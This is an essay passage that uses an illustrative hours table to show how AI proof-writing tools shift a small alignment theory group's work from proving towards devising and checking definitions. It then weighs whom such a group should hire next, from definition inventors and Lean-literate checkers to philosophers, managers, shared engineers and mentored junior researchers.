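The figures in this example are illustrative. Five theorists each have 1,200 hours a year for research, or 6,000 in total. They work on one candidate definition at a time. For each definition, they devise it and its test cases, work out what follows from it, and check that the results mean what they seem to mean. AI mathematicians that write the proofs cut the time needed to work out what follows from 250 hours to 20, but checking rises from 50 hours to 80 because the group has many more results to read and did not write the proofs.

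| Task | Hours per candidate, before | Hours per candidate, after | Hours per year, before | Hours per year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devising definitions and test cases | 100 | 100 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Proving | 250 | 20 | 3,750 | 600 |
| Checking | 50 | 80 | 750 | 2,400 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Proving takes 92% less time, but the group can examine only twice as many candidates a year, 30 instead of 15. If one candidate in 40 is good, the average wait for a good one falls from 32 months to 16.

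Better provers would not help much more. If proving took no time, the group would get through 33 candidates a year. Halving the time spent on checking would instead give about 37, and halving the time spent on devising definitions would give 40. The group could reach 50 by not checking anything, which will be tempting when a funder wants results, but it would not know which of the 50 were good.

The example gives a small group some reason to stay small, since five people with good AI tools can examine as many definitions as ten could before. It also strengthens one argument for being larger, because a group without access to the best models will fall behind. A group should find out whether it can buy or borrow that access before giving up its independence to get it.

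### Whom to hire next

In this example, proving would have kept three of the five people busy before AI mathematicians. With them, it takes half of one person's time, while devising definitions takes two and a half people and checking takes two. A sixth member who is mainly good at long, difficult proofs would therefore add little, even with an impressive publication record.

The first choice should be someone who invents definitions well and readily gives up bad ones. Irving calls the first skill "definitional creativity" and regards it as a mark of the best theorists. He hopes it will carry over to alignment from other fields and that the right definitions will be fairly shallow, so that newcomers could make progress in six months or a year. Able people have worked on the main questions of agent foundations for over a decade, which gives some reason for doubt. A trial in proposing and attacking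 definitions would be a better test of whether a particular person can move to alignment than a list of their theorems.

Next, the group needs a checker who can read a formal statement in Lean and see what it leaves out, and who knows enough about current AI systems to ask whether the definition applies to any of them. Few people can do both well, so a group may have to divide the job between a logician and someone who works with AI agents, each part-time. A philosopher may also be a good choice, since philosophers practise finding cases that satisfy a definition but violate its purpose. Resolution has advertised for a philosopher in *Research Scientist (Philosophy)*, on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board.

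Making proofs easier to produce also makes a research manager more useful. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares a mathematician using Lean to a program manager who designs a project while people around the world fill in the missing pieces. AI systems can now fill in many of those pieces, but someone still has to divide a vague question into pieces worth filling in. A group that does this badly will now produce irrelevant theorems much faster.

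An engineer is harder to justify in a group of five. Setting up and maintaining the AI tools could save everyone time, but it's probably not a full-time job, and the group can't match Resolution's salaries. Several small groups could share an engineer, or use software that Resolution releases.

The hardest decision concerns junior researchers. They used to learn by proving routine lemmas for someone more experienced, but AI can now do that work. Resolution's founders say that people acquire research judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship, but they do not currently plan to hire anyone who still needs much mentorship. Gillen's team intends to take interns and junior researchers later. Until then, small groups may be among the few places where a newcomer can learn to choose definitions. A junior member could start by writing test cases and looking for flaws in everyone else's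 proposals, and an experienced colleague could review the results each week. Junior members should also prove some theorems without AI, because it is hard to tell whether a definition is useful if you have never tried to use one.
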